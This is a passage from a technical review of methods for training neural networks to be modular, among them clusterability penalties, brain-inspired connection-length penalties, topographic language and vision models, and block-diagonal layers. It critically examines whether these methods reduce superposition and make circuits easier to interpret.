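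With pruning, the penalty did produce real structure. The cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, well below the values for the shuffled networks. But test error rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, a substantial loss on a task as easy as MNIST, and about 46% of the weight still connected neurons in different groups. The penalty acted on eigenvalues that concern divisions into two to four groups, while the cut in the table is for 12, so the test may understate how well the penalty did what it was designed to do.

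Another method takes less compute because it changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average size the same, and then trained as usual. On full-size MNIST, the cut fell from 10.02 to 8.72 without pruning and from 8.88 to 5.75 with it, while test accuracy stayed at about 98%. Training evidently did little to undo the initial division.

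This worked much less well in convolutional networks, where Filan and colleagues used a milder factor of 0.8 for weights between different tags. In small networks trained on MNIST, the cut fell only from 10.69 to 10.53 without pruning and from 10.46 to 10.15 with it, and none of the pruned networks beat their shuffles. None of the larger VGG networks beat their shuffles either, with or without pruning. Filan and colleagues concluded that they had failed to induce clusterability in convolutional networks.

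### Rewarding weight inside chosen clusters

In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (February 2025; retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* in July), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues introduced a simpler penalty that takes much less computation. They divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into k clusters and pair the clusters up. Their clusterability score, C, is the share of squared weight that lies inside the pairs. C is 1/k when all weights are about the same size and 1 when no weight crosses between clusters.

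They first looked for clusters in networks trained without the penalty. They adapted spectral clustering to a single weight matrix and applied it to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. With two clusters, C was only about 0.6, against 0.5 by chance, and it fell as the number of clusters rose. A variant that grouped weights by how similarly they changed during training did slightly better, but this advantage disappeared once training with the penalty began.

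They therefore stopped searching for good clusters and divided the list of neurons arbitrarily into equal consecutive groups. This should lose nothing in a hidden layer trained from scratch, because the neurons start out interchangeable. In a pretrained model, however, the neurons already have roles, and an arbitrary grouping separates neurons whose roles are related.

Training then minimises

loss = cross-entropy − λ × (sum of C over the chosen matrices)

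where cross-entropy is the usual measure of error for classifiers and language models. The team tried an initial period without the penalty, but found that its length didn't matter and mostly left it out.

Let I be the sum of squared weights inside clusters and T the sum of all squared weights. The derivative of C = I/T with respect to a crossing weight w is −2wI/T², so the penalty shrinks each crossing weight in proportion to its size, like weight decay applied only to those weights. For a weight inside a cluster, the derivative is 2w(T − I)/T², so the penalty makes the weight grow slightly, an effect that fades as C approaches 1.

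The penalty was very strong compared with the cross-entropy loss. Golechha and colleagues give λ as 40 in the text and 20 in their table of settings. With λ = 40, raising C from 0.25 to 0.97 in one matrix lowers the total loss by 29. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so dividing into clusters would lower the total loss even if the network lost everything it had learned. This may be why they found the results stable across different values of λ.

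### How modular the networks became

C rose to nearly 1 in every kind of network tested. In Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, C with four clusters rose from 0.24 to 0.97 over two epochs of fine-tuning (two passes through the training data). With two clusters it rose from 0.60 to 0.98, and with eight from 0.12 to 0.95.

A value of 0.97 makes the division look cleaner than it is, because squaring makes small weights count for little. Suppose the weights within the four clusters all have one size and the weights crossing between clusters all have another. The crossing weights are then about a ninth as large as the others, but there are three times as many of them, so they hold about a quarter of the total absolute weight. If the inputs vary independently, the crossing weights contribute only about 3% of the variance in a neuron's input. If the inputs rise and fall together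 and the weights have the same sign, the crossing weights can supply a quarter of that input.

The cleanest result came from a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, which here means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. It solved the task completely, and every component became fully clusterable. Nanda and colleagues (2023) had found that such transformers represent numbers by sines and cosines of a few frequencies. This network's embeddings had a very similar frequency pattern, so it had probably learned the same algorithm. The pattern doesn't show whether each frequency stayed in one cluster. Checking that would have directly tested whether features lined up with modules.

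Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a sample of Wikipedia and applied the penalty to the matrices that lead into and out of each layer's MLP, the block of neurons that follows attention. In GPT-2 small, they measured how far C could rise in each matrix separately before performance fell. The input matrices could become more modular than the output matrices in every layer except the first. They also trained the input matrices of all the layers together. When they extended the work to Google's Gemma, the modular model did worse than the ordinary one.

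Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, independently tested the penalty on harder image tasks. They used a similar but larger network, with hidden layers of 512 neurons, and datasets with 100 classes (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100) instead of ten. They report that the penalty concentrated the weights inside the clusters as intended but damaged accuracy. The penalty was a baseline for their own method, which sends each image to one group of neurons, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. But their result fits the Gemma one, in that dividing the network hurts performance only a little when the task is easy for the network and more when it is hard.

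### Tests of specialisation

Golechha and colleagues tested what the clusters did by switching them off, which meant setting their activations to zero. They switched off all but one cluster to see whether it was sufficient for recognising a class, and switched off only that cluster to see whether it was necessary. In the CIFAR-10 network, one of the four clusters was both sufficient and necessary for recognising deer, and another for trucks. In February they concluded that the clusters had specialised.

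(They describe the network's accuracy as above 95% for every class. This is probably accuracy on the training images, because the network had only one convolutional layer. Filan and colleagues' much larger VGG networks reached 86–91% on CIFAR-10 test images.)

The deer and truck clusters are weak evidence for the penalty. Sixteen neurons picked arbitrarily from an ordinary network will also matter more for some classes than for others, and with ten classes and four groups, a few striking cases are likely. The modular network's clusters should therefore be compared with arbitrary groups from an ordinary network. In the July version, Golechha and colleagues reported that the modular network's clusters were no more specialised, and that training for modularity had not brought the benefits they expected. Rossigneux and Haroun likewise found that clusters trained with the penalty did not take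 on roles related to the classes.

The GPT-2 result is harder to interpret because the paper defines the number in its chart in two ways. The chart sorts test examples by a number from 1 to 4, and low numbers were more common in the modular model. The main text of the February version defines the number as how many clusters a correct prediction needs. An example scored 1 would then depend on a single cluster, which suggests specialisation. An appendix defines it as how many clusters fail when each is the only one left on. Any of the other three clusters could then handle an example scored 1 on its own, which suggests that the clusters duplicate each other.

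The appendix's reading is probably right, since the appendix describes how the team calculated the values. On that reading, every cluster failed on its own for about 30% of examples in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular model. When three of four clusters can each make the same prediction alone, the result is nearly the opposite of what someone who wants to study modules separately would hope for. It might also mean that the clusters barely mattered for those predictions, because attention and the residual stream carry information past the MLPs.

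The conclusions of this work changed over time. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) first reported specialised clusters and smaller circuits in a workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*. The February 2025 version repeated both findings and added the language models. The July version had a neutral title and dropped the claim of specialisation, but kept the finding of smaller circuits and the counting argument about how many directions fit in a layer. A day after posting it, Golechha, Cope and Schoots withdrew the 2024 paper, saying that some of its interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques had not scaled well.

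### Smaller circuits

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. To find the circuit for each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed weights that didn't affect performance on that class and counted how many were left. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more parameters on average than those in the modular network, and the difference ranged from 33% to 90% for individual classes. The modular network's circuits were therefore about 38% smaller on average. In the 2024 paper, the figures for individual MNIST digits range from 8% to 68% and average 38%.

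The 61.25% figure dates from 2024, when the method was somewhat different. Golechha, Cope and Schoots found their clusters by spectral clustering instead of choosing them arbitrarily, and their formula for clusterability used plain weights instead of squared weights. The later versions give the same average without mentioning that the method changed.

The smaller circuits may also result directly from removing weights, with no change in how the network organises its computation. The penalised layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, of which 1,024 are inside the four 16 × 16 clusters and 3,072 cross between clusters. The July version incorrectly gives the number of cross-cluster weights as 1,024.

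These 3,072 weights are only about 1.1% of the roughly 270,000 in the network, but each circuit was smaller still, at less than about 1% of the network, or 2,700 weights. Training with the penalty drives three quarters of the layer's weights towards zero, and the search for a circuit then discards them. If about half of an ordinary circuit's weights are in this layer, losing three quarters of those would account for the whole 38%.

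*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found that pruning a vision transformer reduced the number of weights in its circuits but not the number of nodes, meaning single activations or parts of attention heads. Zhang measured modularity as the gap between the model's normalised cut and that of shuffled copies. The gap grew from 0.27 to 0.54 when pruning removed 70% of the weights, and to 1.03 at 90%. Circuits for individual classes contained about three times fewer weights at 70% pruning and nine times fewer at 90%. Among circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well, a circuit took up 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the pruned models. Circuits for different classes overlapped as much as before pruning.

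Pruning differs from a clusterability penalty, and Zhang's models were much larger than the CIFAR-10 network. But Golechha and colleagues counted weights, so their result could have the same explanation. A circuit with fewer weights is still easier to trace by hand, but it doesn't necessarily involve fewer neurons or features.

### Ways around the penalty

C depends only on the matrices that the penalty covers. In the CIFAR-10 network, the penalty covered one layer, which held about 1.5% of the weights. The matrices before and after it were dense, so a feature such as "has wheels" could stay spread across all four clusters and be recombined at the output. C could equal 1 even if each cluster had learned a similar copy of the same computation.

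Language models have more ways for information to pass between modules. When the penalty makes an MLP's input matrix modular, each cluster of neurons can read only from its own part of the residual stream. But the attention layers also read from and write to the residual stream, and if their matrices are dense, they can copy a feature from one part to another, even if the MLPs in every layer are modular.

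Copying features into more than one part of the residual stream uses up dimensions and can make superposition worse. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so dividing it equally among four clusters gives each a part with 192. Suppose the stream holds 1,000 equally important features in evenly spread directions. In the undivided stream, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to about 0.3. If each feature is in only one part, each part holds 250 features and the sum is still about 0.3. If two clusters use each feature, each part has to hold 500 and the sum rises to about 1.6.

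Rescaling can also raise C without making the network more modular. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor doesn't change the network's output. Suppose one neuron has a single incoming weight of 1 from inside its cluster, and another has a single incoming weight of 1 from outside its cluster. C is then 0.5. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 raises C to 0.9999. With the outgoing weights rescaled to compensate, the network's output is the same, and the second neuron still gets all its information from another cluster.

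Filan and colleagues noticed this problem with their own penalty. After each training step, they rescaled every hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias to a fixed overall size, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. Golechha and colleagues describe no such correction. Penalising neighbouring matrices as well makes the trick less useful, because shrinking a neuron's incoming weights enlarges its outgoing weights, and those that cross between clusters are then penalised more. In language models, the normalisation step before each MLP has a learned scale for each dimension of the residual stream, which allows a similar trick on the input side.

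Even without any of these routes, C doesn't reward monosemantic neurons. Rotating the activations within each cluster, on either side of the matrix, changes neither the sum of squared weights in each block nor C. A cluster with one feature per neuron therefore gets the same score as one in which every neuron mixes all the cluster's features. Rotation can change the normalised cut, which uses absolute values, but the cut doesn't favour one-to-one connections either. For a fixed grouping and fixed total squared weight, spreading the weight inside a group over more connections lowers the cut.

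### Which outcomes the experiments allow

These experiments measured weights, accuracy with clusters switched off, and the number of weights in circuits. None of them counted features or measured how much features overlap, so there is no evidence that a clusterability penalty gives each feature its own neuron inside a single module. Golechha and colleagues' July result counts somewhat against this outcome. If the features that identify a class had gathered in one module, switching that module off should have lowered accuracy on that class more than switching off arbitrary neurons in an ordinary network. The result doesn't rule the outcome out, because low-level features such as edges could each sit in one module and still serve every class.

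Relocated superposition fits the data well, because C does not depend on whether features overlap inside a cluster. The data also fit an outcome in which features stay spread across clusters and mix through unpenalised weights, especially for the CIFAR-10 network and the language models with dense attention. The duplication suggested by the GPT-2 chart would be a form of this second outcome.

Some networks may also have dropped features. Filan and colleagues' pruned networks and the networks Rossigneux and Haroun trained lost accuracy, and the modular Gemma did worse. Dropped features would explain this, but so would extra interference or being unable to combine features in different clusters. Where performance held up, as on modular addition, the network probably kept the features it needed, though it could have lost a rare one without much effect on the average loss.

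Sparse autoencoders could help distinguish these outcomes, because they estimate feature directions even when features don't line up with neurons. One could then check whether each direction stays within a cluster and how much the directions in the same cluster overlap. Golechha and colleagues left the training of sparse autoencoders on modular models to future work.

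## Penalties on the length of connections

Penalties on connection length give every neuron a position in space and penalize long connections, so neurons that depend on each other tend to end up close together. Unlike clusterability penalties, they do not include groups in the loss, but modules may form as a by-product. The idea comes from neuroscience. Brains are highly modular, and a fibre between two distant brain cells uses energy, takes up space and delays the signal. Artificial networks normally have no pressure to keep connections short, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties on weights.

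### Brain-inspired modular training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, turned this idea into a method called brain-inspired modular training (BIMT). They lay the network out on a flat sheet. Each layer is a row of evenly spaced neurons, and neighbouring rows are a distance y* apart. If two connected neurons sit at fractions u and v of the way along their rows, the connection between them has length

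d = A|u − v| + y*

where the distance scale A is the width of a row. Training then minimises

loss = prediction error + λ(Σ d|w| + y* Σ |b|)

The sums cover every weight w and every bias b, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the values used for modular addition, A = 2 and y* = 0.5, the penalty per unit of weight is five times as large for a connection from one end of a row to the opposite end of the next row as for a vertical connection.

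The penalty pulls each weight towards zero at a rate of λd, whatever the weight's size. A weight stays nonzero only if shrinking it would raise the prediction error faster than that, so a long connection has to be more useful than a short one to remain.

Penalising connection length closes some of the loopholes in clusterability penalties. BIMT normally penalises every weight matrix, so features can't mix through a dense neighbouring layer without adding to the penalty. Rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't reduce the penalty much either. If its incoming connections contribute P and its outgoing ones contribute Q, rescaling can lower the total from P + Q to no less than 2√(PQ).

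Gradient descent often leaves some long connections in place, so BIMT also swaps neurons, typically every 200 training steps. It ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights. For each of the top k (6 or 30 in most experiments), it finds the swap within the layer that would give the lowest length penalty, and makes that swap if it would reduce the penalty. Swapped neurons keep all their connections.

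### A swap worked by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, with one of each on the left and one of each on the right. Let A = 2 and y* = 1, so a vertical connection has length 1 and a diagonal one has length 3. Hidden neuron P starts on the left but connects the right input to the right output. Hidden neuron Q starts on the right but connects the left input to the left output.

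| Connection | Weight | Cost before swap | Cost after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right input to P | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| P to right output | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Left input to Q | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Q to left output | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 21 | 7 |

Before and after the swap, the left output is 3 × ReLU(left input) and the right output is ReLU(2 × right input), because P and Q keep their connections. The swap changes only their positions, which reduces the penalty on connection length by two thirds.

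Gradient descent alone would have difficulty replacing long connections with short ones. It would have to grow the short connections while the network still used the long ones, and at first the new weights would increase the penalty without reducing the error.

A swap can't reduce superposition directly, because it only reorders the rows of W, the matrix that holds the feature directions. This leaves every overlap in WᵀW, and so every capacity, unchanged. Each neuron also responds to the same features as before. A swap can affect the features only by changing how strongly later training penalizes each weight.

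### What L1, distance and swapping each do

If A is zero, every connection has the same length and the penalty becomes an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights. Even this part of BIMT favours the neuron basis, much as an L1 penalty on activations does. For example, if a linear layer of two neurons passes on two features, the absolute weights add up to 4 when each neuron carries one feature and to 5.66 when the features are rotated by 45°.

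But L1 doesn't stop features from sharing a neuron. Two features stored in opposite directions on a single neuron, as h = f₁ − f₂, need incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Their absolute values sum to 4, the same as for two separate neurons. If the network has a spare neuron, only the prediction error favors separating the features.

The distance term also discourages features in different parts of the network from sharing a neuron, because a neuron that serves one feature on the far left and another on the far right needs long connections for at least one of them. Features with neighbouring inputs and outputs can share a neuron with almost no added connection length. In a row of 100 neurons with A = 2 and y* = 0.5, shifting one end of a vertical connection by one place lengthens it from 0.50 to 0.52, or 4%. The distance term therefore does little to prevent sharing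 within a small region, which is how relocated superposition could arise.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark compared the parts of their method on a small regression problem, where a network with two hidden layers had to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ from four inputs. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network without visible modules. Adding either the distance penalty or swapping made the network easier to read, and adding both produced the simplest diagram, with two parallel modules. The full method had a slightly higher test loss than unpenalised training, but lower than L1 alone.

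They also removed the smallest weights from each network and tracked the loss. The full method and L1 with distance did best, ahead of L1 alone. So in this test, the distance term accounted for the extra sparsity, while swapping mainly made the layout neater. They judged the modules by eye, and on only one task.

### Results on small tasks

BIMT's clearest successes are on formulas with a known structure. In one task, the network computed x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which have no inputs in common. BIMT split it into two modules with no visible connections between them, each using only the inputs its formula needs. In another task, the outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and one hidden layer had three active neurons after training, one for each square. In a third, the network computed the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), and one layer kept a single active neuron, whose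 activation closely tracked the quantity under the square root.

For these tasks, modules and neurons line up with meaningful features, as advocates of modularity hope. The match is less clean in a more abstract task, where the network had to compute the result of applying two reorderings of four objects in succession. The 24 possible reorderings, or permutations, form the group S₄. Nine neurons in the network's embedding stayed active. One gave the sign of the permutation, +1 for even and −1 for odd, and the others picked out subgroups and related sets.

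Liu, Gan and Tegmark note that the 3 × 3 matrices that can represent this group also have nine entries. But the match in number seems to be partly a coincidence. The best linear map they found from such matrices to the learned embedding left 56% of the embedding's squared size unexplained, and 100 random starts gave the same result. The sign neuron alone rules out an exact match, because no weighted sum of the nine entries equals the sign. The researchers suggest that the network combined several representations to get a sparser one. That would fit the L1 penalty, which favors neurons that are zero for many permutations.

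A small transformer received a pair x₁ and y₁ = wx₁, then a new x, and had to output wx. To do this, it only had to infer the ratio w. Pairs of neurons encoded w nonlinearly, and no single neuron determined it.

Applying BIMT to transformers also required compromises. All layers that write to the residual stream have to share one ordering of its neurons, which limits how they can be swapped. The normalisation layers conflicted with sparsity, so the team removed them.

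The cost in performance varied with the task:

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Sums of squares | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance formula | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Inferring w (transformer) | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Modular addition | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| S₄ permutations | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
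| MNIST | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The loss for the distance formula rose about elevenfold, though the typical error was only about 0.04 on outputs of up to 2.8. On MNIST, the number of mistakes rose by a third.

### Visible modules without separate functions

On addition modulo 59, BIMT produced a tree-like diagram with three modules. In two, the embeddings of the 59 numbers formed a circle across two neurons, and in the third they formed a bow tie across three. Earlier work needed extra processing to reveal such circles, but here they lined up with individual neurons, probably because the L1 penalty also covered the embeddings.

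The modules looked separate but depended on one another. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which was removed. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare this to majority voting. The comparison is imperfect, since if one of three reliable voters is removed, the other two should still give the right answer.

Another explanation is that each module alone barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on this kind of task score a candidate answer by how well it agrees with the sum on several circles. On one circle, a candidate that is off by δ scores cos(2πkδ/59), where k is the circle's frequency. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.994. Adding a second circle with k = 8 widens this gap from 0.006 to about 0.3. If BIMT's network works similarly, each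 module helps to rule out wrong answers that the others barely distinguish from the correct one. All three modules would then contribute to one function, and studying one in isolation would explain little about how the network reaches an answer.

The details of the layout also depend on chance. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the starting weights left the modules mostly in the same places but considerably changed the connections from the second hidden layer to the output. A diagram of one trained network therefore doesn't reliably show the layout of another.

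### Did these tasks need superposition?

The tidy neurons in these experiments don't show that BIMT can reduce superposition unless ordinary training would have produced some. For the formulas, it probably wouldn't have, because they involve only a few intermediate quantities and the networks had more than enough neurons. The inputs were also never sparse, since each was a random number between −1 and 1. In the squaring model of Scherlis and colleagues, overlap has no benefit for equally important features that are always on.

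For modular addition, whether the network has superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are the coordinates of the circles, each has its own neuron and there is no superposition. If each of the 59 numbers is a feature, as in Liu, Liu and Gore's work on tokens, the network packs them into about seven dimensions. BIMT would then have left them far less room than they had in the original 32-dimensional embedding.

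MNIST is more likely to involve many sparse features, such as strokes in particular places. In the first layer of the MNIST network, 38 neurons kept large weights. Liu, Gan and Tegmark describe these neurons' patterns as more complex than edges, but did not test whether each neuron stood for one feature. Training also moved the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, probably because the two digits look alike. Grouping outputs that use the same features helps shorten connections, but it makes sharing neurons more harmful when those features occur together.

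### A test with automated circuit discovery

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether BIMT makes circuits easier to find. Nainani trained five MNIST networks, one for each combination of BIMT's ingredients, and looked for the neurons that detect circles and straight lines.

The search used activation patching. To find neurons that detect circles, for example, it ran a network on an 8 and on a 3, then copied activations one at a time from the first run into the second. It added a neuron to the circuit if copying its activation brought the output closer to the output for the 8. The logit difference in the table measures how far the circuit's output was from the full network's, so lower is better.

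| Training | Logit difference, circles | Logit difference, lines | Connections in circuit, circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 13.7% |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 4.5% |
| L1 and swapping | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 3.7% |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 1.8% |
| Full BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 1.4% |

L1 alone accounts for most of the improvement. BIMT did clearly better than L1 for circles, but the two were indistinguishable for lines. The gain from L1 may also be partly an effect of scale, because smaller weights can produce smaller outputs, which would reduce the logit difference without making the circuit more faithful. The circle circuits from BIMT were 97.0% accurate when used directly to tell 3s from 8s, and those from L1 were 96.1% accurate.

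The distance term again reduced the number of connections more than swapping did. But Nainani notes that a network that is already sparse yields sparse circuits, so the smaller circuits don't show that BIMT organised the computation differently. The error ranges come from resampling images for a single network per method, so they leave out variation between training runs, which may matter given how sensitive BIMT is to its starting weights.

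Searching for circuits was only about 2% faster with BIMT than without any penalty. Swapping made training much slower and raised its memory use by almost half.

Nainani calls superposition the biggest threat to the method. Modular training might make a network so sparse that all its remaining neurons become polysemantic, in which case finding a circuit would not explain it. Nainani left this for future work.

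### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds the activity of its hidden layer back into the same layer at each time step, so its neurons can form modules within one layer. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained such a network, with 400 hidden neurons in a 20 × 20 grid, on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. They grouped the neurons by how much each one's activity varied during each task, then checked whether neurons in the same group were neighbours.

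With BIMT, the groups were more compact than in almost all of 10,000 random rearrangements of the same neurons, and fewer neurons had no neighbour from their own group. With L1 alone, or no penalty, the groups were scattered as if at random. BIMT also gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than L1 did, but the two methods were about equal when the neurons were in a single line instead of a grid, and also on a harder set of 84 tasks.

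This separates the effect of L1 from the effects of distance and swapping more cleanly than the diagrams do. But it tests where neurons are, so rearranging an L1 network's neurons after training could improve its result without changing what the network computes. Liu, Khona and colleagues did not switch modules off to see which tasks the network then did worse on.

Only about 100 of the 400 neurons remained important, which could make superposition worse. If the layer had to represent 200 independent and equally important features, 400 neurons could give each feature its own dimension, but with 100 neurons the average capacity per feature could be at most 1/2. The 20 tasks may need far fewer features, but the example shows how a penalty that removes neurons can work against the order it creates.

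The strongest evidence against expecting monosemantic neurons comes from *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (2023). Achterberg and colleagues placed recurrent networks in three-dimensional space and constrained how their neurons communicated. The networks became modular and "small-world", meaning that neurons connect mostly to near neighbours but can reach any other neuron in a few steps. Neurons with similar functions settled near one another. Yet individual neurons in the same networks were mixed-selective, meaning that they responded to combinations of task variables.

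Mixed selectivity shows that penalizing connection length can produce modules without giving each variable its own neuron. It doesn't establish superposition, because a rotated basis would also produce mixed selectivity.

These networks were also penalised for communicability, a measure of how easily signals pass between two neurons along all the paths that connect them. Later work suggests that this matters for modularity. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) compared such networks with L1 networks across a range of penalty strengths, using up to 1,000 networks of each kind, and concluded that the spatial constraints lead to a particular, more ordered kind of modularity. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026), penalising communicability directly promoted modular, small-world networks most consistently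 when combined with realistic brain geometry and starting weights based on brain data. In the same paper, networks with sparse, structured connections were not always modular.

### Making neighbouring neurons respond alike

Topographic models also place neurons in space, but most don't penalise the length of connections. They encourage neighbouring neurons to behave similarly, as many neighbouring cells in the brain do. This can produce patches of neurons with related functions even when the weights remain dense, so the patches aren't necessarily structural modules.

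Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a language model similar to GPT-2 small with 784 neurons in a 28 × 28 grid at the output of each attention and MLP layer. For pairs of neurons in small neighbourhoods, they compared the correlation r between the neurons' activations with the inverse of the distance between them. The spatial loss is

½(1 − corr(r, 1/distance))

It is 0 when correlation between neurons falls off with distance exactly as 1/distance does, up to a constant scale and shift.

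*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) instead restricts communication inside attention. Normally, attention compares a "query" from one token with a "key" from another, number by number. Topoformer compares each number in the key with the sum of a local patch of numbers in the query. The layer that processes the output of attention also has only local connections. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) arranges each layer's neurons on a sheet and adds a training reward for weights that resemble a blurred copy of themselves, so that neighbouring neurons have similar incoming weights.

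The cost in performance ranged from slight to severe:

| Model | Test | Ordinary | Topographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | Validation loss | 2.966 | 3.075 |
| TopoLM | BLiMP (grammar) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| TopoLM | GLUE (language understanding) | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Topoformer, 16 layers | GLUE | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| Topoformer, 1 layer | Film review sentiment | 83% | 75% |

TopoLM's higher validation loss is equivalent to choosing among 21.7 equally likely next tokens instead of 19.4. Rathi and colleagues suggest that TopoLM's better GLUE score came from less overfitting. In Topoformer's GLUE comparison, the ordinary model also had only one attention head per layer. A standard model with several heads scored 78.1, so Topoformer's full design, including the single head, lowered the score by closer to three points than two.

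Deb and colleagues report that their language models performed almost as well as ordinary ones on BLiMP, but their image models lost more performance. With the strongest penalty, accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, fell by 25%, compared with 41% for the best earlier model of a comparable kind. In a milder setting matched to another earlier method, accuracy fell by 3%, compared with 6% for that method.

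### Why similar neighbours can still be polysemantic

A neuron can resemble its neighbours and still respond to several unrelated features. If two neighbours both respond equally to French and to recipes, their activations are perfectly correlated. If one responds only to French and the other only to recipes, and the two features are independent, the correlation is zero. Rewarding similarity between neighbours therefore favours the first pair, in which both neurons are polysemantic.

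This pressure can also create overlap, as in an example with five neurons in a row and two independent features. In a sharp arrangement, the first three neurons respond only to feature 1 and the last two only to feature 2. In a gradual arrangement, the neurons respond to feature 1 with strengths 1, 0.92, 0.71, 0.38 and 0, and to feature 2 with the same strengths in reverse order.

| | Sharp boundary | Gradual change |
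|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic neurons | 5 | 2 |
| Overlap between the two feature directions | 0 | 0.48 |
| TopoLM's spatial loss | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The spatial loss is three times lower for the gradual arrangement, even though it makes most neurons polysemantic and gives two features overlapping directions in a layer with room for five. The prediction error would discourage this, and a trained model has many more features and neurons than this example. But the spatial loss itself does not favour monosemantic neurons.

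Measurements of Topoformer fit this. Rathi and colleagues mapped how strongly its neurons preferred verbs or nouns and scored the map with Moran's I, which is near 0 for a random arrangement and 1 for perfect clustering. Topoformer scored 0.66, compared with 0.48 for TopoLM and 0.11 for an ordinary model. Yet only 11% of Topoformer's neurons had a statistically significant preference for verbs or nouns, and its map was smooth mostly because neighbouring neurons shared weak preferences.

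Binhuraib and colleagues say that polysemantic neurons remain a problem. Topoformer's average activity, for example, was very similar for sentences about animate and inanimate things, differing by a small deviation from a common pattern, and the same was true of the ordinary model. Topography made the deviations easier to see on a map but did not separate them into different neurons.

When neighbouring neurons respond similarly, a layer can also have fewer dimensions for representing features. Deb and colleagues measured effective dimensionality, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of a layer's activity along its principal axes. If four neurons with equal variance form two independent pairs, and the correlation within each pair is ρ, the effective dimensionality is 4/(1 + ρ²), which falls from 4 to 2 as ρ rises from 0 to 1. Among the trained models, those with smoother maps had lower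 effective dimensionality, and differences in performance did not explain the decline.

The neurons had become partly redundant. In one topographic language model, Deb and colleagues shrank the topographic layers' weights by 80%, cutting the whole model from 125.6 to 102.3 million parameters, and performance held up well when the topography was strong. Redundancy is useful for compression, but it means that several neurons do the work of one. If the layer still has to represent as many features, they must share fewer effective dimensions. Low effective dimensionality doesn't prove that this happened, because rare features can occupy directions with little variance, and none of these studies counted the features their models represented.

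## Fixed blocks and routed experts

Designers can build modules into a network's architecture, either by leaving out the connections between them or by adding a component that chooses which modules run for each input. Both designs save computation, and training can't undo the division, whereas penalties only encourage a network to keep its connections inside modules.

### Block-diagonal layers

A block-diagonal matrix has square blocks of weights along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A dense matrix between two layers of 1,024 neurons has 1,048,576 weights. Dividing each layer into four groups of 256 leaves four blocks of 65,536 weights, or 262,144 in total, which is a quarter as many. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per input, so the number of operations also falls to a quarter. Convolutional networks have an equivalent called grouped convolution, in which each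 group of output channels depends on only one group of input channels.

If every layer used the same four groups, they would form four separate networks until a dense layer joined them. Designers therefore usually mix the groups, for example by reordering the neurons so that each group in the next layer receives 64 neurons from each of the previous four. After two such layers, every output can depend on every input. A Monarch matrix does this within a single layer by multiplying two block-diagonal matrices with a reordering between them. If each of the two has 32 blocks of 32 × 32, the Monarch matrix uses 65,536 weights, a sixteenth as many as the dense matrix above.

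This mixing makes the blocks less useful for interpretability, because a feature that starts in one group can reach all the others a layer later, as it could through a transformer's dense attention layers.

### Loss at equal compute

The saved operations can be used to make the layer wider, as Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues point out in *Compute Better Spent* (2024). If the number of blocks grows as the square root of the width d, the matrix has d^1.5 weights instead of d². A million weights are then enough for either a dense layer of 1,000 neurons or a block-diagonal layer of 10,000, in 100 blocks of 100. The block-diagonal layer has ten times as many dimensions for the same computation, whereas dividing a layer of fixed width adds no room for features.

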